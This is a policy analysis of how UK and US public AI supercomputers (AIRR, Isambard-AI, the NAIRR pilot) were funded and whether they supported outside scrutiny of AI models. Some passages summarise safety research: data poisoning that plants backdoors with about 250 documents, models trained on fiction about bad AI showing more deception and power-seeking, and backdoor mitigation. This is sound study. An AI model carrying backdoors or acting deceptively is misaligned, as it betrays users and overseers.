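GPT-3 would have fitted on the same server as BLOOM, but OpenAI had not released its weights. British academics inspecting closed models like this one would still have depended on the developer, or on something like the platform for private models that the panel left out of its recommendations.

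### Does the compute divide weaken scrutiny?

The term "compute divide" comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since deep learning, the approach behind today's large models, took off in 2012. It described a divide between large firms and universities outside the world's top 50, which suggests that extra public compute could help some academics much more than others. But it studied participation in research, and a university can publish fewer papers at AI conferences without doing any less to examine companies' models.

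Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) directly addressed the scrutiny of large models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Besiroglu and one of his co-authors, Neil Thompson, had also written the paper behind the UK panel's claim about AI and productivity growth. From a dataset of about 650 notable AI models, the team examined the quarter that used the most computation for their time. To avoid favouring companies, they left out models that were notable only because many people used them. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working entirely in industry produced 81%.

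The difference between companies and academics was even greater for models like GPT-3. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and academics alone built one. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that, among research groups presenting at the leading AI conference NeurIPS in 2021, those with industry members had used hardware about five times as powerful as the others had.

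These figures show that academics had stopped building most of the largest models, but the evidence that this reduced scrutiny is less direct. Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether researchers who presented new models at NeurIPS had published their code, which outsiders need to repeat or test the work. Their statistical model predicted that a paper written entirely by industry authors was about 32 percentage points less likely to come with code than one written entirely by academics. The result is plausible but comes from only 94 papers, and published code is only one condition for outside scrutiny.

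The rest of their case is about incentives. Companies have good reasons to find faults that would make a product less useful, but weaker reasons to look for harms to other people or to publish what they find. Academics are more independent and gain from publishing. The team cited a critical paper on large language models after which, according to press reports, one of its authors lost her job at Google. The example fairly illustrates the pressure on company researchers, but it also shows that they sometimes publish criticism.

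Besiroglu and colleagues recommended giving public compute first to research that companies were likely to neglect, including work on understanding large models and making them safer. They did not expect hardware alone to be enough, and also called for structured access and independent audits. They suggested the NAIRR could set a standard procedure for giving outside researchers access to companies' models, which neither panel had proposed.

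Their data on BERT, a language model whose weights Google released in 2018, show how much academics can do without training anything themselves. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. These papers covered both improvements to the model and its faults.

More recent evidence supports the idea that open models can make up for some of the shortage of compute. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, along with some rejected submissions, and surveyed 229 authors. Academics led about three-quarters of the roughly 6,500 papers. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs, and Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular. About 49% of the papers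 concerned running finished models, 36% adapting them, and only 13% training them from scratch.

Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and how often other researchers cited a paper, and a stronger one when they measured total computing power instead. A lack of accelerators had not stopped academics from publishing on large models. However, only about a sixth of the papers reported how many GPUs they used. The team could compare the published number with the author's own account for 140 papers, and 46% of those authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported. The study also could not count projects that researchers never attempted because they had too little hardware.

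Four GPUs seems to be typical of what academics can get as well as what they use. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four 80-gigabyte A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for BLOOM at two bytes per weight. Compressing the weights would make them fit but may change the behaviour under study. Even a small award of public compute would help researchers avoid this problem.

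Awards may not go to those who need them most. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also found that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, made up about 71% of the people using shared national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and received roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A large public machine with the same pattern of use would mostly help universities that were already better equipped.

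### The rising cost of testing agents

In 2022, GovAI estimated the compute cost of a study of bias in GPT-3 at less than $100. Many tests now cost much more because developers sell models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, reading files and using other software. An agent may call the model dozens of times in one attempt at a task, and the tester pays for every call.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of running one agent on eight standard tests at roughly $800 in API fees. At that price, testing ten agents five times each would cost $40,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reported several hundred dollars for a single run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a related test that includes images. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on many tests, did not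 run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing test because the run was expected to cost about $20,000.

The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling, but testers usually want to examine the newest models, which tend to use more computation per task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argued that rising testing costs strain small academic groups and have helped private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis take over some of the work. These firms are independent of the developers, but they choose which tests to run and must satisfy their own customers.

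Researchers are trying to test agents with less computation. One approach runs only the tasks that best predict an agent's overall score. Another, used in *EarlyEval*, stops a task once its outcome looks predictable. Both are sensible ways to rank agents, but they are less suitable for finding rare and dangerous behaviour, which may appear only in the tasks or final steps that the tester skipped.

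Researchers testing an agent that uses an open model can run the model on public accelerators instead of paying API fees. If the agent uses a closed model, they still have to pay those fees, and most of the money goes to the company whose model is being tested or to a cloud provider that sells access to it.

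## What did the UK build, and did government evaluators use it?

The UK opened two AI supercomputers with more than twice as many accelerators as the panel requested, but the larger one opened two years late. In November 2023, eight months after the review, ministers promised government evaluators priority access. The evaluators have since used the larger machine for at least one study, on how attackers can tamper with a model's training data. It is unclear whether they have tested a company's model on a public machine.

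### From the Budget to Bletchley Park

The week after the review came out, the government promised about £900 million for two of its recommendations, the exascale supercomputer and the AIRR, subject to the usual business case. *The UK Exascale Project Summary*, by the project's director (Parsons, 2023), quotes the relevant passage of the Budget. Ministers said the machines would help researchers understand climate change and discover drugs, and would "maximise our potential in AI", but did not mention examining AI models.

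The passage also left unclear whether the £900 million included a separate AI facility, as Coveney and Highfield (2023) complained in *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*. The government may have meant only that an exascale machine full of GPUs would suit AI better than existing machines did. UKRI later cleared this up in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, which puts the AIRR's original share at £100 million.

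In April 2023, ministers announced another £100 million for an expert group, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its job was to help the country "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. The taskforce was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

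By September, the government had said that a new AIRR machine at the University of Bristol would support the taskforce's work on safe AI. *UK to support safe AI with $1.1 billion supercomputer* (2023), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises the official statement and gives the machine's cost as £900 million, which looks like the Budget figure for the entire programme. The university puts the machine's cost at £225 million.

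On 1 November, the opening day of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government tripled the AIRR's funding to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* said the facility would help researchers discover how to make the most advanced models safe "and drive other breakthroughs". The University of Bristol announced that the taskforce would have priority access for its work on the risks of advanced AI, including bioweapons and cyberattacks. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised the new institute priority access too.

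These dates suggest that ministers took the idea of the AIRR from the review and decided later to let evaluators use it. UKRI credits the panel with recommending the facility. But the panel did not name government evaluators as users, and the taskforce did not exist when the Budget set aside the money. Ministers may have had safety in mind in March without saying so, but then it is odd that they mentioned drugs and the climate instead.

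Worries about safety may also have made the AIRR larger, since the government announced the extra £200 million at a summit on the risks of AI. Later that month it promised another £500 million over two years, as UKRI recorded in *AI Research Resource funding opportunity launches*.

### Dawn, Isambard-AI and Zenith

The AIRR began with two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs and Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200s, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025), guidance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Each GH200 combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU of the H100 generation.

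At the summit, the government expected Dawn to be running within two months. Isambard-AI took longer and opened in stages. Between January and early June 2025, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU hours on its small first phase, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The full machine, which came online in July 2025, can do that much work in about 18 hours.

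The two machines together had 6,472 accelerators; the panel had wanted 3,000 by the summer of 2023. One project using all of Isambard-AI could train GPT-4 in about three and a half months, under the assumptions used earlier for H100s.

In January 2026, the UK government promised £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The resulting new machine, Zenith, uses AMD chips, and the university formally launched it in June. Cambridge University Hospitals reported that Zenith replaced Dawn, which had supported more than 350 projects.

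The government has given several figures for the cost of the first phase. It announced £300 million in 2023, but DSIT's contract notice *PS24280* (2025) describes a £250 million programme. In later guidance, the department expects investment in Dawn and Isambard-AI to reach about £350 million by 2030. The figures may cover different periods and running costs.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The exascale project ran into much more difficulty. In September 2023, Parsons expected a 250-petaflop system in 2024 and an exaflop by 2026 or 2027. The finished machine would have had about 24,000 GPUs, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, and served both AI and traditional simulation. The government's requirements, as he listed them, reserved 20% for industry projects but nothing for people examining AI models.

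The new Labour government shelved the Edinburgh machine and the extra £500 million for the AIRR in August 2024, a month after the general election. Labour and the Conservatives then argued at length about whether the previous government had ever allocated money for the project, as Salmon (2026) recounts in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. techUK (2025) said "inconsistent compute policy" had worsened the shortage of public computing.

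Labour revived the project in 2025 with up to £750 million. In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, published that July, the government said the new machine would come online in 2027, replace ARCHER2, and be fast enough to rank among the world's top five when the roadmap was written. Even if the new timetable holds, Britain will miss the panel's goal of one exaflop by 2026.

The interruption affected the study of AI models less than other research, because Isambard-AI was already under construction and has more than enough chips to run or fine-tune the largest open models. Climate scientists and physicists had been relying on Edinburgh for simulations that needed a much larger machine.

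### A twentyfold expansion

The roadmap also revived the expansion of the AIRR. The government committed more than £1 billion to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, with annual spending expected to pass £300 million in 2029.

These figures are maximum speeds at low precision. Under the earlier assumptions, Isambard-AI would sustain only about 2.2 exaflops while training a large model. The factor of twenty is still meaningful if the government measures the new machines the same way.

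A twentyfold increase will probably not narrow the compute divide. In the same document, the government forecast that demand for frontier AI compute would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. The expansion would still let many more people examine open models at once.

The government plans to rent some of the new capacity from cloud companies and may let private partners design, build or operate some of the machines. It has promised to keep public access and strategic control. Evaluators would need those promises to be specific if the company running a machine also sold the model they were testing.

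The government has continued to fund computing through other programmes. In June 2026, ministers announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, presented mainly as support for British chip companies. The plan included investment in a new national supercomputer, according to Verdict's *UK government to boost AI hardware*. Bristol wants funding for a larger successor to Isambard-AI on the field opposite, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*.

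### Who gets time on the AIRR

In its roadmap, the government divided AIRR time between general use, scientific missions, and separate tracks for two government bodies, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies and supports strategic projects. General use is open to academics, businesses, and the public sector, so a regulator could apply.

The ordinary routes to computing time are UKRI's calls for applications. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* and the DSIT guidance show that the main calls have offered very different amounts of it.

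| Route | Main applicants | GPU hours per project | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in academia, industry and other organisations | Up to 10,000 in three months | First use of an AI supercomputer, and testing code and methods |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 in three months | Early development of AI products |
| Innovator | Researchers in academia, industry and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 in six months | Research that extends what AI can do |
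| AI for Science | Researchers in academia, industry and other organisations | 200,000 to 1,000,000 in six months | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven research |
| AI open access | The same groups and the public sector | 50,000 to 1,400,000 in six or twelve months | The same priorities as AI for Science |

A Gateway award would be enough to run four or five chips continuously for the full three months, which is plenty for many tests of an open model. The largest open-access award would be enough to train GPT-3 about six times, so a team could train several large models on different data and compare them.

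Neither of the two largest calls lists AI safety as a priority. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) also left safety out of its four priority areas, which were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials and defence. Safety researchers could have applied under fundamental research, but the government said it was especially interested in "embodied AI", which controls robots.

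When UKRI invited researchers to try the machines early, its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* gave AI safety as one example of basic AI research. Sovereign AI has a separate scheme for companies, and its *Strategic Assets* lists "trust & assurance" among the scheme's focus areas. The scheme could therefore help a start-up that sells tests of AI systems.

UKRI's awards provide computing time but no money, so a university team testing a closed model would have to pay the API fees from other funds.

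When the government presented the AIRR at Bletchley Park, it put safe AI first. But in July 2025, when Isambard-AI came fully online, the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* gave priority to projects supporting economic growth and the health service. Ministers had largely returned to the purposes of the 2023 review, though evaluators kept their reserved track.

### What the AI Security Institute did with its access

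AISI is better placed than any other user to examine models, because the roadmap allows it to divide its share of the AIRR among its own projects without competing against scientists and start-ups. The government said AISI would use this share to evaluate foundation models, analyse the risks of frontier AI, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It did not say how many chips or hours AISI would get.

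AISI, which has an annual budget of £66 million, says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and the exascale programme. The larger figure is the value of entire programmes that AISI shares with thousands of other users, and the Edinburgh machine has yet to open, so the figure gives little idea of how much computing AISI uses.

AISI also has access to leading companies' models before release through its relationships with those companies. This access does not depend on owning a supercomputer, and AISI lists it separately from its access to compute. AISI probably tests most closed models through the companies' own interfaces, although the government's promises of priority access are not enough to confirm this.

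Public machines could still help with such tests. AISI's staff could use them to run the simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack, or to train an open model to search for questions that get past a closed model's safeguards. They could also test open models on dangerous subjects without sending the questions to a company.

AISI's most clearly documented use of the AIRR is a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, described in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Developers train language models on trillions of words from the public web, where anyone can publish text. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model a "backdoor", a hidden fault that appears only when somebody uses a particular trigger.

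The team tried poisoning models of various sizes on Isambard-AI and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough across a wide range of sizes. Many researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more, so that a model trained on ten times as much text would need 2,500.

The study is valuable to public evaluators because it concerns a weakness that every developer has to guard against. But it does not show whether anyone has planted a backdoor in a particular commercial model. It was also not an independent inspection of Anthropic's products, since Anthropic took part as a research partner.

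In another study of training data, Geodesic Research worked with AISI to test whether a model would behave like the deceptive or dangerous AI in much science fiction if it learned from such stories. The team wrote artificial news, research articles and fiction that showed AI in a good or bad light, mixed these texts into the training data of language models it built from scratch, and compared how the models behaved.

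The models trained on bad examples showed more deception and power-seeking, and those trained on good examples showed less. Positive texts had a strong effect even when they made up just 0.1% of the data. The university says OpenAI has since used Geodesic's artificial texts in its own experiments. But the university was publicising its machine, and its short account leaves out how the team measured deception and how large the models were.

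### How much time went to studying models

By mid-2026, Isambard-AI had supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. The University of Bristol does not break these down by subject. It describes ten projects, two of which concern AI security, but it presumably chose them for variety, so they are a poor guide to how researchers used the machine overall.

The university reports GPU hours for several of the ten but not for the two security studies. A company developing models to diagnose dementia received one million hours through Sovereign AI. A team at University College London used more than half a million to build language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The team is also using the project to study how far such models generalise from their training data rather than memorise it.

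Some useful scrutiny of AI has come from projects unrelated to safety. Researchers at Manchester and University College London tested claims that general-purpose forecasting models can predict almost anything, including financial markets. They used 50,000 GPU hours to build more than 600 specialised models with data from 94 countries, and found that these predicted financial outcomes better than the general models did. That result would matter to an investor deciding whether to buy a general forecasting product. The team published its models so that others could check it.

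DSIT's formal objectives for the AIRR included "safer AI", more scientific output, a skilled workforce and wider use of AI. In February 2025, it hired the consultancy London Economics for about £265,000 to assess whether the programme had met them. The government published the evaluation in November 2026.

According to Salmon, the consultants judged the early AIRR a success and called the speed of its construction "remarkable". They counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. The machines had enough capacity during the period studied, though demand was nearing the limit. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more applications than it could accept. Salmon's account also covers skills and partnerships with industry, but it doesn't report whether the AIRR led to safer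 AI or how much time was spent studying models.

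## What became of the National AI Research Resource, and was it used to study models?

The United States has not built the NAIRR that the task force designed. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a much smaller pilot, using existing federal machines and resources contributed by companies. Its first call for projects gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, including the testing of AI systems, but the next call listed safety as one of thirteen subjects. Some researchers have used the pilot to study large models, but the federal centre that tests frontier models appears to have relied on other arrangements.

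### How the pilot began

The task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years and suggested a pilot as an optional first step. President Biden, rather than Congress, ordered the NAIRR pilot. His Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, directed NSF to launch it within 90 days. NSF held a planning meeting with other agencies, academics and companies on 7 November, and the pilot opened on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline.

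In its launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, NSF called the pilot a proof of concept that would help attract the investment needed for a full NAIRR. Ten other federal agencies joined, including the standards institute NIST. The 25 companies and nonprofits that also joined included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The pilot kept the task force's separate zones for open and secure research and added one programme for software and another for teaching.

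President Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman confirmed that year that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported a lasting NAIRR operation, and in September NSF invited bids to run one.

### Priority for safety in the first call

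Researchers had until 1 March 2024 to answer the first call, with proposals of no more than three pages. The call instructions from the NAIRR Pilot put the emphasis on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and gave five examples of suitable research:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making it easier to understand what models have learned, and protecting privacy
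- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to cause a mistake
- checking that models act in line with society's values and obey safety guarantees

A project to test a chatbot for dangerous advice would have fitted the first example easily, and a study of a model's internal workings would have fitted the third. Most of the other examples favoured people trying to improve AI systems. Reviewers' first criterion was how well a proposal matched the theme, and they could consider projects in health care, the environment and education only "secondarily".

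The interim report suggested favouring research on trustworthiness. The task force dropped the idea from its final plan, but the pilot adopted it for one round.

The White House (2024) credited the pilot to both Biden's order and the task force's recommendations. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, gives the pilot the same four goals the task force had set for the NAIRR, except that trustworthy AI had become "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", a phrase from the title of Biden's order. The task force had already made trustworthiness one of the NAIRR's purposes, but the priority given to safety and testing probably came from the order.

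The first call offered time on federal computers and a selection of datasets. According to slides in NSF's *NAIRR Pilot*, API access to trained models would come with the second call. First-round researchers could examine open models or train their own, but they needed money from elsewhere to query leading closed models such as GPT-4.

The publication rules were more helpful. Applicants had to produce open, publishable results, and the pilot posted each project's title, summary and lead researcher online. A company that contributed computing time could not expect a researcher to keep an embarrassing result private. However, projects normally had to finish within six months, which is short for a study that involves training several models.

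### The second call

The second call opened on 6 May 2024 and did offer access to companies' models as well as computing time, but it no longer gave safety research priority over other fields. An early version of the call, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, lists "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as one of thirteen focus areas, along with others such as cancer treatment and advanced manufacturing.

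The second call made it clearer that public bodies could apply. It was open to federal agencies and to state, local and tribal agencies, which the task force had included in some of its lists of users and omitted from others. Reviewers decided on requests every month, whereas the task force had planned quarterly panels, and projects could last a year. The owner of each machine or model could still set its own eligibility rules.

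### What the projects studied

The first round supported 35 projects. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on the department's own, including the Summit supercomputer. Some researchers investigated the safety and security of language models, and others worked on protecting privacy. The round prioritized safety, but it also included projects to map permafrost damage, identify agricultural pests and build a model for aquatic science.

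The pilot grew quickly after that. By April 2025 it had approved 350 projects from more than 600 requests, according to a presentation by the NSF official in charge of research computing (Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). In September 2026 NSF reported a total of more than 800 research projects. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports about 900 research teams and educators combined, across all 50 states. Isambard-AI in Bristol had supported about 1,000 projects by then, though a project on either system could range from a brief trial to months of training.

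None of these totals separates studies of existing large models from projects that used AI to study something else, so the share of projects that studied such models is unknown. Individual projects do show what kinds of study were possible.

One of the projects Antypas highlighted was a University of Washington study of backdoors, hidden faults that Britain's AI Security Institute also examined in its data-poisoning research. The study's main finding is its title, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*. The pre-training objective is the task a model practises in its main round of training, such as predicting the next word or matching a picture with its caption. A method that removes a backdoor from one model may therefore fail on another that learned from a different task. A developer who has applied a standard clean-up method still needs to show independent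 testers that it worked on the model in question.

Vivek Srikumar of the University of Utah received computing time in the first round to test the accuracy and robustness of compressed language models. Compression reduces the precision of a model's weights or removes some of them, so that the model runs on fewer chips. Academics who rely on compression to run large open models need to know whether the smaller versions still behave like the originals. If compression makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, for example, testing only the compressed version could be unfair to the developer.

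Another featured project on the NAIRR Pilot's home page investigated security problems in language models that write computer code. A team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering aimed to develop ways to make models that process both images and text follow safety rules in uses such as self-driving cars. This is useful safety research, but the public cannot learn from it whether any existing product is safe.

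NSF was also funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, a system designed specifically for examining large models. Antypas listed it among her office's investments, separately from the NAIRR pilot, and described it as a way for scientists to "probe and alter" the internals of models with a trillion parameters. Universities that share such a system don't each have to buy the servers needed to hold a model of that size. The system can include a closed model only if the developer supplies the weights.

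### What companies contributed

Companies contributed chips, cloud services, software, models and staff time to the pilot. NVIDIA promised $30 million in technology over two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. The chip company Cerebras offered computing power and help from its engineers. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat worked with academics on joint projects, which Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* describes.

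Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) puts the cloud company's contribution at one million H100 hours. Under the H100 assumptions used earlier, that is enough to train GPT-3 four or five times, but only about 7% of what GPT-4 needed. It would be a lot of computing for a university that wanted to test open models.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors to the second call, which offered access to foundation models. Neither the launch announcement nor the Department of Energy's account of the awards gives the terms of that access. An ordinary API would have let researchers query a contributor's model and publish its outputs, within the company's terms of use, but not inspect the weights, and nothing in the calls gave them a right to further access.

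The Allen Institute for AI offered resources better suited to close study. By the launch, it had published Dolma, one of the largest open collections of training text, and was about to release an open language model called OLMo. With both the training data and the weights, researchers can trace a model's mistake to the documents that may have caused it. However, OLMo was not one of the leading commercial models.

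All these contributions were voluntary, so a company could decide what to offer and for how long. This raises again the AI Now Institute's worry about researchers who depend on the firms they study. Federal machines gave researchers an alternative, so someone who wanted to publish a critical study of a Microsoft model did not have to run it on Microsoft's cloud. In March 2025, agencies supported 266 projects and industry supported 172, with some projects supported by both.

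### Federal evaluators

NIST was a partner in the NAIRR pilot from the start, but its work on testing AI was separate. Biden's order directed NIST to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous abilities, such as those useful in cyberattacks or the creation of biological weapons. It also directed NIST to work with NSF and the Department of Energy to make test environments available. Some of the same agencies were also responsible for launching the pilot.

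In July 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software that measures how much certain attacks reduce a model's performance. NIST was also planning tests that would reflect how people use AI in practice. Developers or outside researchers could run Dioptra on any machines they had access to, including those in the NAIRR.

The US AI Safety Institute at NIST evaluated frontier models for the government. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Public accounts of the pilot do not list it as a user. It could have applied under the second call, but unlike its British counterpart, it had no reserved share of the machines.

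Pre-release testing depends mainly on cooperation from developers. A place in the NAIRR would have given CAISI computing time but not access to unreleased models. In June 2026 the White House issued another executive order asking for early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### Much less money than planned

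NSF originally planned to end the pilot after two years, in January 2026, but kept it going while choosing an organisation to run a permanent version, according to Government Executive (2026). NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had set a February 2026 deadline for full proposals. On 1 September NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the new operations centre. It would work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which task force member Dan Stanzione ran while helping to design the NAIRR.

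The operations centre resembles the Operating Entity in the task force's plan. The centre will run the website, coordinate the organisations that provide computing and data, and train users. The task force had budgeted about $370 million over six years for the Operating Entity. NSF awarded the centre $35 million, which would last less than seven months at that rate.

The gap in funding for computing is harder to measure but probably larger. The task force wanted $2.25 billion to pay resource providers, including for new machines every two years. The pilot mostly used computers the government had already bought for other scientific work, plus the companies' contributions. CSET's estimate of about 5,000 H100s was for the machines available to the pilot. That is close to the size of Isambard-AI, but the American capacity was spread over several systems that also served other users, so nobody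 could have used it all for one training run.

NSF has continued to pay for large machines outside the NAIRR. It awarded about $457 million for a national computing facility led by the Texas centre. NSF expects the facility to open in fiscal year 2027 with the largest supercomputer at an American academic institution. Another programme provided $83 million in 2026 for scientific data systems, one of which will connect to the NAIRR, according to the Center for High Throughput Computing (2026). AI researchers will benefit from these systems but must share them with physicists, biologists and climate scientists.

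### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can give the NAIRR a permanent legal basis, which the CREATE AI Act would do. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, according to Axios (2024), but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Supporters reintroduced it in the House in 2025 and in the Senate in April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to none in June 2026.

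The task force's draft law made trustworthy AI one of the NAIRR's four purposes. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) lists only two: to advance AI research and research that uses AI, and to develop the workforce's AI skills. It does not contain the words "safety", "trustworthy", "audit" or "evaluation". The senators also left out the ethics review of users' projects, though they kept rules to stop foreign governments from exploiting the research. They did not specify how much money the NAIRR should receive.

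The Senate bill would help government evaluators by making federal agency employees eligible if they have a "demonstrable mission-need", which a CAISI tester could show more easily than a scientific purpose. Staff working for Congress and the courts could apply on the same basis. The bill does not list state regulators, although officials could add them.

FedScoop reported that the CREATE AI Act would provide "structured access to AI models" and testbeds linked to a joint project with NIST. That would matter a good deal for scrutiny of models. But the Senate text of April 2026 lists only "models" and "testbeds", and does not specify what kind of access users would have or give NIST a role. FedScoop may have been describing an earlier version.

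Members of Congress who wanted the government to test AI systems mostly proposed doing so outside the NAIRR. A Senate bill from February 2026 would establish CAISI in law and create testbeds at the national laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which covered both the NAIRR and CAISI. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, with up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, while the NAIRR would remain a resource for researchers.

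The same draft would have NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) lists the threats the testbeds would be used to study, including autonomous cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Obernolte and Trahan's testbeds could be for commercial products, although the task force had said that the NAIRR's validation testbeds should not be. Large developers would also have to report serious safety incidents to the government. In return, the draft would have blocked many state laws on frontier AI, which could leave the public with less oversight if the federal tests were weak.

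The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was by then reworking a separate frontier AI bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the CREATE AI Act does not become law before the new Congress meets, its supporters will have to introduce it a third time. Until it passes, NSF can run the NAIRR as one of its own programmes, but a future director could shrink or close it without Congress having to repeal a law.
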